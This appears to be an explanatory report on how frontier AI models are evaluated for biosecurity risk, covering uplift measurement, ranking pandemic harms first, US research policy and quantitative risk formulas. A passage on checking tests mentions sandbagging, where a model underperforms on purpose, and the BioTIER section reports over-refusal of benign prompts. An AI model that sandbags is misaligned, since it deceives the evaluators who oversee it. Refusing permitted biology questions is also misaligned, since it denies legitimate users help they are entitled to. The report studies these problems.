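# Ranking Biosecurity Harms and Deriving Capability Evaluations for Frontier AI Models

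## What does it mean to derive a capability test from a biosecurity outcome?

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from deliberately creating, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes it from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that what helps a scientist develop a vaccine may also help someone cause an outbreak. The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, therefore test how much these models could help with biological misuse. Governments and independent groups also run their own tests.

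Deriving a capability test from a biosecurity outcome means starting with a harm to prevent and reasoning from it to a task that a model can safely be given. Starting instead with existing biology exam questions is easier, because a computer can mark the answers quickly, but the score measures danger only if a separate argument links those questions to a harm.

A few organisations do most of this work. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards or model cards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads the government's unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. It began as the AI Safety Institute and in 2026 took the name used in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards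 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has tested models with it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, studies both AI models and specialised biological software. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, builds biology tests for AI. The large developers agree on definitions and methods through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

### The vocabulary, on a harmless case

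Suppose a school wants to stop pupils from handing in essays they did not write. The dishonest essay is the outcome, the harm that testing should help prevent. A capability is something a model can do when a competent person prompts it and gives it suitable tools. Here, the capability is writing a passable essay in the style of a fifteen-year-old.

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with a model, compared with the same person without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

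U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

If pupils with a library and a search engine average 40 marks, and pupils who also have the model average 60, then U is 1.5. If people without the model score zero, U has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new capability available. Because U is a ratio, it does not show the starting success rate. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent gives U = 5, and so does a rise from 10 to 50 per cent, although the second adds ten times as many successes.

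Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of tools already available. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers centre their reasoning on it, with search engines as one point of comparison. Pupils could buy essays long before chatbots existed, so a very capable model might add little to a school's cheating problem. Risk also depends on how many pupils are inclined to cheat, as well as on the uplift the model gives them.

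A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which someone must act. For example, a school might decide that pupils will write all their essays in the exam hall once a model's essays get passing marks from markers who do not know a model wrote them.

### From the outcome to the decision

The reasoning has seven steps, each of which can fail in a different way: choose the outcomes, state a threat model, name the capabilities that matter, set a threshold, build tests, check the tests, and decide. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), much the same sequence is emerging practice among developers.

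Evaluators choose which outcomes matter before they measure anything, and that choice depends on values as well as biology. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, argued early for starting with the gravest consequences, which in practice usually means pandemics. Chan and colleagues also want evaluators to concentrate on capabilities tied to large-scale harm. An evaluator who treats every hazardous-looking output as equally worrying has less effort left for the gravest harms and may end up counting the outputs that are easiest to find. Sometimes someone other than the test's builder makes the choice. When Scale AI built a chemistry benchmark with CAISSI, the government picked the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

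A threat model is a stated account of who might cause the outcome, with what resources, and where AI could help. OpenAI requires a version of this, an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, before it tracks a risk area (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The choice of actor needs particular care because AI helps different actors in different ways. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack practical skill, whereas organised groups can pool their skills and use the information. Insiders already have access, which weakens any safeguard built into an AI model. States are already highly capable, so their relative gain may be small but still matter a great deal. An evaluator who considers only lone novices will learn little about the other actors. The threat model should also record how much harm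 to expect without AI, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does separately in each of its scenarios, so that existing risk isn't attributed to the AI model.

Evaluators get from a threat model to capabilities by asking domain experts what currently stops people from causing the harm. The Frontier Model Forum calls these obstacles bottlenecks and gives practical laboratory skill as an example. If novices lack that skill, evaluators look for a model's ability to coach them through laboratory work. If experts pick the wrong bottleneck, a model may fail the test and still help in a way nobody examined. Two models with complementary strengths may also get a user past an obstacle that neither could remove alone.

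Setting the threshold means deciding what level of performance is too high, which the Forum counts among the hardest parts of the work. Developers word their thresholds differently, but a common reference point is the performance of human experts. If a novice with a model still does much worse than a specialist, evaluators may conclude that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that people well below expert level cannot pose an unacceptable risk, which no test score can establish. Timing also matters, because anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can place it just above them.

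Convenience distorts an evaluation most when evaluators build the tests. They cannot ask anyone to perform the dangerous task, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skill. Multiple-choice questions are cheap and easy to repeat, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that exams written for humans may be a poor guide to what models can do in actual use. If the threat model identifies practical work as the difficulty, a quiz on textbook facts measures knowledge that novices could already look up. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of strong prediction. R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for. A proxy could therefore pass with almost three quarters of the variation in performance on similar harmless tasks unexplained,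 and evaluators would still have to extend the inference to the dangerous task.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) derives its tests from two catastrophic outcomes defined in Meta's safety framework. The tests cover two broad domains, knowledge and experimental design, and combine public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests closer to the harmful work itself. Meta states that the suite does not cover every capability that could matter in real use.

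Next, somebody has to check the tests. A low score may mean that the model lacks the capability. It may also mean that the model refused to answer, that it underperformed on purpose (evaluators call this sandbagging), or that the testers made a poor job of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. A high score may mean that the questions were in the training data. Tests also wear out. At saturation, models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart, and Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks had stopped being informative, although a harder group still separated the models. Agreed standards for such checks are young. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", and a companion draft, NIST's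 *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.)

The decision may be to release the model, add safeguards or test further. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers separate the people who run assessments from those who decide, which shields the testers from project pressures. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) uses "if-then" rules to attach a policy response to each threshold. If nobody has agreed on a response beforehand, a worrying result may lead only to an argument about what it means.

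Reassuring results need as much care. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) treats poor performance on proxy tasks as evidence that a model cannot enable the corresponding severe harm. That is reasonable, but the inference depends on every earlier link in the chain. To illustrate, if an evaluator were 90 per cent sure of each of the five links between the outcome and the decision, and the doubts were independent, confidence in the whole chain would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. In practice, developers revisit earlier links as they work, and may run a study with human participants just to find out whether a supposed bottleneck is real.

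### Three kinds of evaluation

In its taxonomy of biological safety evaluations for AI, the Frontier Model Forum sorts them by method into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators score and compare models. Because it is repeatable and usually automatic, it can show that one model outperforms another or that a new version has improved sharply, but it cannot show what a person would do with the answers. Scale AI ran about 30 models on DualChem, its 600-question chemistry benchmark. The models were typically right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but the published figures are accuracy scores. Measuring uplift would require comparing novices who have a model with novices who don't.

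Red teaming is open-ended probing by experts who try to get harmful help from a model. The experts adapt as they go, so they can find weaknesses in safeguards and kinds of risk that a fixed list of questions would miss. A success proves that the model can produce the material. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red teams tend to stop there, without testing whether a user could act on it, and seldom measure what the same person could have done with a search engine. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work because developers often publish only a short summary.

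A controlled study compares people who have a model with people who have only other resources, usually by assigning them at random. Some studies take place on computers and others in a laboratory. Of the three methods, only this one measures uplift directly. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the model works alone, to show whether participants contributed anything or just passed on its output. These studies are slow and expensive. They can miss a real effect if the sample is small, and they can overstate what a malicious actor could do, because organisers give participants a clear goal, materials and a workplace, all of which a malicious actor would have to find unaided.

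The taxonomy also sorts evaluations by what they examine: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, or the ability to carry out steps automatically. Any of these can also serve as a safeguard evaluation, which measures what a model still reveals with its protections on. SecureBio's BioTIER, for example, uses 542 prompts to test whether models refuse hazardous requests and still answer benign ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one model's score for answering benign prompts rising from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November, well after its system card would have been written. A safeguard score should therefore be reported with the date of the test, and it is a poor guide to capability because a model that refuses may still be able to answer.

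The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes how developers combine these methods into increasingly resource-intensive assessments. A relative capability assessment tests whether a new model is weaker than one already judged safe; it relies mostly on benchmarks and takes days. If the new model is stronger, a bottleneck assessment examines the skills that experts consider decisive, which can take a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation assessment, participants work through a harmless imitation of a long part of the scenario, with and without the model. This assessment depends least on guessing the right bottleneck, but it takes too many resources to repeat for every release.

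### Language models and biological AI models

Most of these methods were developed for general language models, the kind behind chatbots. These models are trained on text of every sort and can provide explanations, plans, computer code and troubleshooting. Biological AI models are trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences or protein structures, and are used to predict the effects of changing a sequence or to propose new sequences. Chan and colleagues report that one such model, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs.

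Language models and biological models call for different tests. A model that reads and writes only sequences cannot take a virology exam, and the quality of a protein it proposes may remain unknown until someone makes it in a laboratory. Their likely users also differ. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question, while many biological models require skill in both programming and biology. The available responses differ too. A developer can delay the release of a language model that crosses a threshold, but nobody can recall open-source biological software that people have already copied. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, which examined 57 leading ones in detail and found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

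The separation is weakening because language models now work as agents that plan a task, operate other software and act on the results. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes two effects of combining agents with biological tools. An agent may lower the barrier to entry by operating a difficult tool for someone who could not, and it may raise the ceiling of harm by extending what experts can do. Evaluators who test the agent and the tool separately may miss either effect. RAND has begun to test them together. It measured whether seven agents could choose a suitable biological tool for a given task, then examined how they handled two such tools.

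## Which biological harms should be ranked first?

Biological harms range from the poisoning of one person to a pandemic, and no evaluator has time to test how much an AI model could help with each one. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, makes a detailed case for putting pandemics first. It is the journal version of a preprint that made the case a year earlier, and its co-authors include Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

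They started from the complaint that developers and policymakers had not agreed which harms were most worth preventing. The few published studies therefore tested for different risks under different assumptions, and readers could not compare the results or use them to predict how risky the next model would be.

### The case for pandemics

Evaluators cannot test for every possible accident or misuse, so they should begin with capabilities that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of a pathogen transmissible enough to start a pandemic. Toxins, and pathogens that do not pass from person to person, can hurt large groups, but their harm is self-limited, while a pandemic pathogen can keep spreading. Its spread can also strain hospitals and force containment measures that do damage of their own. Pannu and colleagues include similar events in animals, plants and the wider environment in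 this category.

The toll of a biological attack depends heavily on how well the agent spreads from person to person. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, a single case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If R is 0.5, the whole outbreak averages about two cases, including the first. If the agent does not spread between people, R is zero and the toll depends on how many people the attacker can expose directly.

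R depends on immunity, behaviour and the public health response as well as on the microbe, and many infections pass between people without threatening a pandemic. The argument covers only pathogens that could spread widely despite these factors, which is a much smaller group than "transmissible agents".

Pannu and colleagues regard this narrowness as an advantage. Restricting scientific information is practically and legally difficult, especially in biology, so they want evaluators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". A testing programme that treated most of microbiology as suspect would burden a great deal of useful research for little gain in safety.

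### What the ranking borrows from research oversight

Biologists faced a similar problem long before concerns about AI. Some legitimate experiments produce knowledge that another person could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. Officials call this dual-use research of concern, and scientists and policymakers have spent years working out which experiments deserve extra review. Pannu and colleagues argue that AI evaluators should build on that work. Biological AI models are meant to speed up laboratory work or replace trial and error at the bench with software, so the experiments that worry reviewers are a reasonable guide to which model capabilities should worry them. For each category of research, they give examples of corresponding AI capabilities. When they wrote, scientists had fully realised and validated only one of those capabilities.

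The two categories of risky research come from a May 2024 US Government policy on federally funded research. Category 1 covered work with agents on official lists if experts could reasonably expect it to produce one of nine outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or harder to detect, and reviewers judged that someone could misuse the results.

Category 2 covered pathogens with pandemic potential, which the policy defined as those likely capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread" among humans and likely to cause moderate to severe disease or death. Research fell into Category 2 if experts could reasonably expect it to make such a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent in humans, help it evade immunity, or bring back an eradicated one. Reviewers also had to judge that the result might pose a significant threat to public health, to the capacity of health systems to function,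 or to national security.

Research that met both definitions counted as Category 2. A funding agency could approve Category 1 work after its own review, but before Category 2 work could be approved, the government department above the agency had to convene a panel from several disciplines. Category 2 researchers then had to report on their progress twice a year instead of once. The policy therefore ranked pandemics first. Pannu and colleagues apply this ranking to AI testing, and recommend that evaluators assess every capability the paper lists but give priority to those in Category 2.

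The policy's Category 2 covered only human disease, but Pannu and colleagues also prioritize animal and plant pandemics. An evaluator who copied the government's definition word for word would leave those out.

### Capabilities or lists of pathogens?

Pannu and colleagues advise against basing tests on a list of dangerous pathogens and checking what a model knows about each one. A list cannot include pathogens that nobody has made yet, and biotechnologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms to produce new traits, so the danger need not belong to any one species. They quote an earlier judgement that such lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. They also draw on the 2006 Lemon-Relman report from the US National Academies, which urged governments to consider the properties that make a pathogen threatening and how new technology might alter them.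 A government that relies on a list may also feel safer than it should and stop looking for new risks.

Lists of organisms make rules easy to follow, because anyone can check whether an organism is on one. Pannu and colleagues would keep them for controlling access to whole organisms, for instance through export controls. Evaluating models by capability avoids the need to keep a list current, but capabilities are much vaguer. Two experts may disagree about whether a model's advice amounts to an ability to make a pathogen more transmissible, and Pannu and colleagues accept that the evaluations will be subjective and inconsistent without concrete measures.

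They extend the same advice to specific threat scenarios, because nobody can predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. This is hard to reconcile with the common practice of stating a threat model before testing, which evaluators do because AI helps different actors in different ways. A weaker version of the advice is easier to accept: a single imagined plot should not decide which capabilities get tested, but evaluators will still need some account of the actor to interpret the results.

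### Where the 2024 policy stands now

On 20 July 2026 the White House replaced the policy behind this ranking with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is research that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes that make a biological agent more dangerous. Research that might fit this definition but does not clearly do so can receive funding if an independent body first reviews it and recommends that it go ahead.

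During the changeover, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from NIH, the US government's medical research agency, keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency has its own requirements in place. Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

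The US Government describes the new policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, the direction Pannu and colleagues recommended. But the policy has no Category 2, so pandemics no longer have their own tier. A consequence now counts if it is substantially negative for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Pandemics qualify, but the examples also include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an agricultural commodity. This does not refute the argument for ranking pandemics first, which rests on how contagion works, but evaluators can no longer cite current US research policy in support of that order.

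The policy also does little to govern AI directly. Purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents in software, is outside the prohibition unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make or modify the agent. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with the outright ban on funding the laboratory work. Evaluators test a model before anyone takes its output into a laboratory, so the policy gives them some useful definitions but no rule for that stage.

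A broad definition of harm also has drawbacks. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. Pannu and colleagues had hoped to avoid similar drawbacks in AI by keeping the priority narrow.

### Common harms, likely harms and easier attacks

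Traditional biosafety, as Pannu and colleagues acknowledge, instead pays more attention to harms that are less serious but more common and expected. This is sensible because frequent accidents leave records that show safety officers which precautions work. Deliberately caused pandemics have left no such record, so an evaluator who starts with them has the least evidence to work from.

Pannu and colleagues reply that the potential harm to the public is large enough to justify the different order. Their argument is stronger for AI evaluation than for a laboratory, because safety officers will still work to prevent the spills and needle injuries that AI evaluators neglect. If a laboratory's own safety officer neglects them, probably nobody else will prevent them.

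Likelihood is harder to account for. If one harm is a thousand times worse than another but ten thousand times less likely, its expected toll is lower, yet a ranking by severity alone would still put it first. The 2024 policy partly addresses this problem because it asked reviewers to consider only "reasonably anticipated" results, meaning those that relevant experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood. This excluded results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. The category that Pannu and colleagues borrowed therefore includes a minimum likelihood, but it applies only to whether an experiment would produce a dangerous result, not to whether anyone would then attempt an attack.

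The public record of attempted biological attacks is thin, and experts interpret it in opposite ways. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two camps. Sceptics stress how hard it is to make, store and spread a biological weapon, and note that no major attack has occurred in recent decades despite constant warnings. Pessimists think the barriers of knowledge and technique are falling. Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving non-state actors and biological weapons of strategic scale, though outsiders cannot check this claim.

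EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic flagged five instances, between December 2025 and August 2026, of people using its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. Five ambiguous cases cannot support an estimate of how often people attempt attacks, let alone attacks of a particular size.

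Ranking harms by severity is practical when nobody can estimate their likelihood with confidence, because experts can at least say a good deal about whether an agent spreads. This is a reasonable basis for now, but if governments released better evidence about what malicious actors attempt, the order might have to change, and pandemics might no longer come first.

The ranking can also miss attacks that are smaller but easier. CNAS found that lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had repeatedly attempted biological attacks, but with limited success because the work is so complex. If complexity has held them back, the first additional attacks that AI makes possible may well be simple ones with agents that do not spread. An evaluator who tests only for pandemic capabilities would not be testing for these simpler attacks.

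Pannu and colleagues could reply that their ranking excludes nothing, since they say that every capability in their table warrants assessment. But evaluators whose budget runs out early will test only the capabilities ranked first. Pannu and colleagues could also reply that they expect the different capabilities to advance together to some degree, although they call for more work to establish this. If they are right, a test for the gravest capability would give some warning about lesser ones, because a model that can help with a harder task can probably help with an easier one. But a model that fails the harder task may still be quite useful for the easier one, so a reassuring result about pandemics gives little reassurance about smaller attacks.

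### When a harm becomes a matter of national security

Governments also rank harms by whether they threaten national security, which depends only partly on the death toll. The August 2024 CNAS report is a useful record of how security analysts approached the question early on. It covers who might want to cause a harm and how that harm would affect a state.

CNAS thought governments were unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks in the near term, because such weapons are unwieldy and can harm the attacker's own people. It warned that AI might one day make their effects more precise, and that a state might then find them worth using, for example to sabotage another country's food supply. This possibility was speculative, but it shows that ranking harms by their effect on a country's security can give very different results from ranking them by deaths, since a damaged harvest might badly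 weaken a country while killing few people directly.

CNAS worried more about non-state actors. Its most pressing concern was that AI tools might soon help them obtain biological agents faster, particularly by troubleshooting failed experiments. It judged AI's actual effect on biological risk at the time to be marginal, but it was assessing the models of mid-2024, which were far weaker than today's. CNAS also thought policymakers had underrated the risk from well-intentioned scientists' routine work. An accidental pandemic would spread just like a deliberate one, but accidents fit poorly into a security framework built around adversaries.

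Later official statements concentrate on deliberate misuse. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Nextgov, warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules". In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined others in signing an open letter that asked US lawmakers to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. The signatories saw a real possibility that the knowledge barriers keeping bad actors from biological weapons would erode.

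Ken McCallum, director general of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, said in his annual threat speech on 13 October 2026 that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He was referring to the possibility that extremist groups would use AI to develop them, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. EconoTimes reported him as saying that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. The speech also covered hostile states such as Iran and Russia, and Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) includes AI in its summary of the main threats. During 2026, MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, where its staff work with experts from the UK AI Security Institute and other agencies.

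In these documents, a biological harm is a security matter if someone could inflict it deliberately and it could damage something the state depends on, such as its hospitals, its farms or its people's safety. An engineered pandemic meets both conditions, so rankings based on security and rankings based on contagion both put it at the top. They may differ on lesser harms. Pannu and colleagues would rank a fast-spreading livestock disease above a non-transmissible attack on a parliament, while a security service might well do the reverse. None of the documents gives a number of deaths or a cost at which a harm becomes a security matter.

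### Catastrophe in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biology, the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon; the statute treats chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same way. The statute includes a version of marginal risk, because it excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from other sources.

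The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher casualty threshold than California's law. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's model. One route to such harm was the creation or use of a biological or other mass-casualty weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, and the amended text adopts California's definition.

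All these figures are far below the toll of a pandemic, and none of the definitions requires an agent to spread. Suppose a model gave expert-level help with an attack that used a non-transmissible agent and seriously injured 60 people. This would meet California's definition of a catastrophe, although Pannu and colleagues leave self-limited harms of this type until later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. A developer that tested only for pandemic capabilities could follow the ranking and still have no evidence about a risk that its framework has to cover.

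The statutes cannot replace the ranking because they set a threshold for harm but do not rank the harms above it. Sixty injuries and sixty million deaths both exceed the threshold, and a developer with limited time still has to decide which to investigate first.

### BioTIER, a ranking in use

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark puts a ranking to practical use. As *BioTIER* (2026) explains, it sorts biological knowledge into three tiers, each with its own rule about access:

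| Tier | What it contains | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | Narrow topics with the highest risk, a minute share of biomedical knowledge | No general user; developers should also keep the material out of training data |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Research topics with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists, through models with controlled access |
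| Related Biology | Harmless topics, and general or well-known facts about risky ones | Everyone |

BioTIER's design has much in common with the argument for ranking pandemics first. Its top tier is deliberately small, so that the strictest rule affects very little science, and its middle tier takes its name from the older system of research oversight. But Pannu and colleagues rank capabilities by the harm they could enable, whereas BioTIER ranks topics by how dangerous it would be to discuss them with a stranger. A refusal rule probably has to work this way, because a model must either answer or refuse each question it receives. However, ranking by topic has some of the same weakness as a list, since someone has to foresee which topics belong in the top tier.

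Experts with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts. For each model, SecureBio reports a "refuse" score, the share of prompts from the upper two tiers that the model declines, and a "permit" score, the share of Related Biology prompts that it answers. In early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, whose permit score had just jumped to 57 per cent, still refused about 99 per cent of the hazardous prompts. Grok 4.7 answered at least 97 per cent of the permissible prompts but refused only about 80 per cent of the hazardous ones, down from 88.5 per cent a month before. Which model has better safeguards depends on how much worse it is to answer a dangerous question than to refuse a harmless one, which the scores don't measure.

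The refuse score also merges the two tiers the ranking was meant to separate. If each tier had, say, 50 prompts, a model that refused 40 from the top tier and all 50 from the middle tier would score 90 per cent. A model that refused all 50 from the top tier and 40 from the middle tier would get the same score, although the first model had answered ten of the most dangerous questions in the set. Anyone using BioTIER to guard against catastrophe would need the top tier's score on its own.

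Both scores measure refusals, not capability. For example, when SecureBio tested Gemini 3.1 Pro a second time, the model's refuse score had risen from 46 to 74 per cent. Previously the model itself had declined, but now almost all the refusals came from a filter that blocked the exchange. SecureBio took this as a sign of a new or stricter safeguard around the model, not a change in the model's own behaviour.

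## How can biological risks be scored and compared?

A ranking by severity alone leaves out likelihood. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and aircraft estimate both how often accidents will happen and how much damage they will do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, adapted this approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and tested it on cyberattacks. Seven months later, Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues tried it on biological misuse as well, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They wanted a common unit because developers word their safety thresholds too differently for outsiders to compare them easily.

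### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm per year that an analyst should expect from one kind of attack:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm each success causes. Analysts choose the unit of harm beforehand. Anterola and colleagues use dollars for cyberattacks and casualties for biology, so they don't have to assign a dollar value to a life.

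AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all the kinds of attack in the model:

AI-enabled harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks values with AI, and 0 marks values without it. The formula expresses marginal risk and keeps the three terms separate because AI could raise any of them: more people might try, a larger share of attempts might succeed, or each success might do more damage. In their main cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attempts and, for less sophisticated attackers, the success rate. They hold the harm per success fixed.

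Averages can mislead when they combine many small harms. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the cyber calculation gives about $67.9 billion in additional harm a year if anyone can use the model. Roughly 73 per cent of that comes from phishing and other common, low-skill crime. Anterola and colleagues compare the total with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, but note that the law's figure applies to a single incident. A yearly total can therefore be many times the legal figure even if it includes no catastrophe.

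Biology probably has the opposite problem, because a few very large events could account for most of the expected toll. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method is likely to underestimate total risk when rare outcomes are extreme, and they recommend modelling such risks separately. This limitation is important for anyone who accepts the argument for putting pandemics first.

### Why the chance of success is a product

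An attack usually has several stages, and all of them must succeed. If p₁ is the probability of completing the first stage, p₂ is the probability of completing the second given that the first succeeded, and so on, then for k stages:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each probability in the formula is conditional on success at the earlier stages, so the formula does not assume that the stages are independent. A group that has managed one difficult stage is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to manage the next. An analyst who multiplied the average success rates of all attackers at each stage would therefore get too low an answer.

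Anterola and colleagues give an example from cybersecurity, in which an attacker breaks into a company's network and takes control of it. Multiplying the probabilities of all the stages gives about 0.084, or roughly one success in twelve attempts. They then vary the probabilities of two stages, holding the others fixed: moving from the first compromised computer to others (0.50 to 0.80) and getting data out of the network (0.70 to 0.95). The attack's overall probability of success then ranges from about 0.05 to about 0.12.

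The probabilities of the two stages multiply to 0.35 at the low end of their ranges and 0.76 at the high end, while the other stages together contribute a constant factor of roughly 0.155. The chance of success therefore more than doubles from the low end to the high end, even though neither range looks especially wide. If the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same, expected harm more than doubles too.

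The example shows how the formula behaves, but it is not a good estimate of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues took the stage probabilities from a ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the SaferAI methodology, and applied them to a different type of attack, in which different stages are difficult. They call the result a placeholder and leave it out of their headline totals.

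Multiplication is wrong for a stage that an attacker can complete in more than one way. An intruder might get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If these routes succeed independently with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is higher than either a or b, so modelling only one route underestimates the risk. Murray and colleagues admit that they have not included every possible route, and for simplicity they omit the correction term that modellers normally add for missing ones.

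Because the score is a product, an attack cannot succeed more often than its hardest stage allows, so even a large improvement at another stage makes little difference while the hardest one remains nearly impossible. Anterola and colleagues find this reassuring for biology, where information is only part of the difficulty, but they regard the reassurance as temporary because specialised AI tools and laboratory automation may make the practical stages easier.

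### What the release multiplier does

The same model can do more or less harm depending on who can use it and with what restrictions. Anterola and colleagues handle this with a multiplier, s:

AI-enabled harm under a release condition = s × AI-enabled harm under public access

The multiplier s is 1 for public access, where anyone can send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It falls below 1 if the developer admits only vetted customers. It can rise above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Since s can exceed 1, it is not a probability or a percentage of users.

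The calculation can also be used in reverse to work out how much protection a developer would need. To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. An auditor could check restrictions against that figure. The calculation doesn't show that any existing vetting and monitoring system achieves such a reduction, and the paper's values of s are unsourced assumptions.

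The simplest form of the multiplier reduces the harm from every attacker by the same proportion, but real restrictions are unlikely to work so evenly. Identity checks might stop nearly all casual users but very few members of a well-funded group with stolen accounts. The more detailed version of the formula allows a different multiplier for each kind of attack, but someone has to estimate each one.

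The underlying cyber figures are also uncertain. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure rises or falls in proportion. The calculation also ignores the help that AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access, for which the estimate exceeds $1 billion across the whole range. Even if defenders cancelled out all the low-skill crime, the central estimate would still be about $18 billion.

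### Six steps from a scenario to a number

The formulas are simple, but finding numbers to put in them takes nearly all the effort. Murray and colleagues divide this work into six steps.

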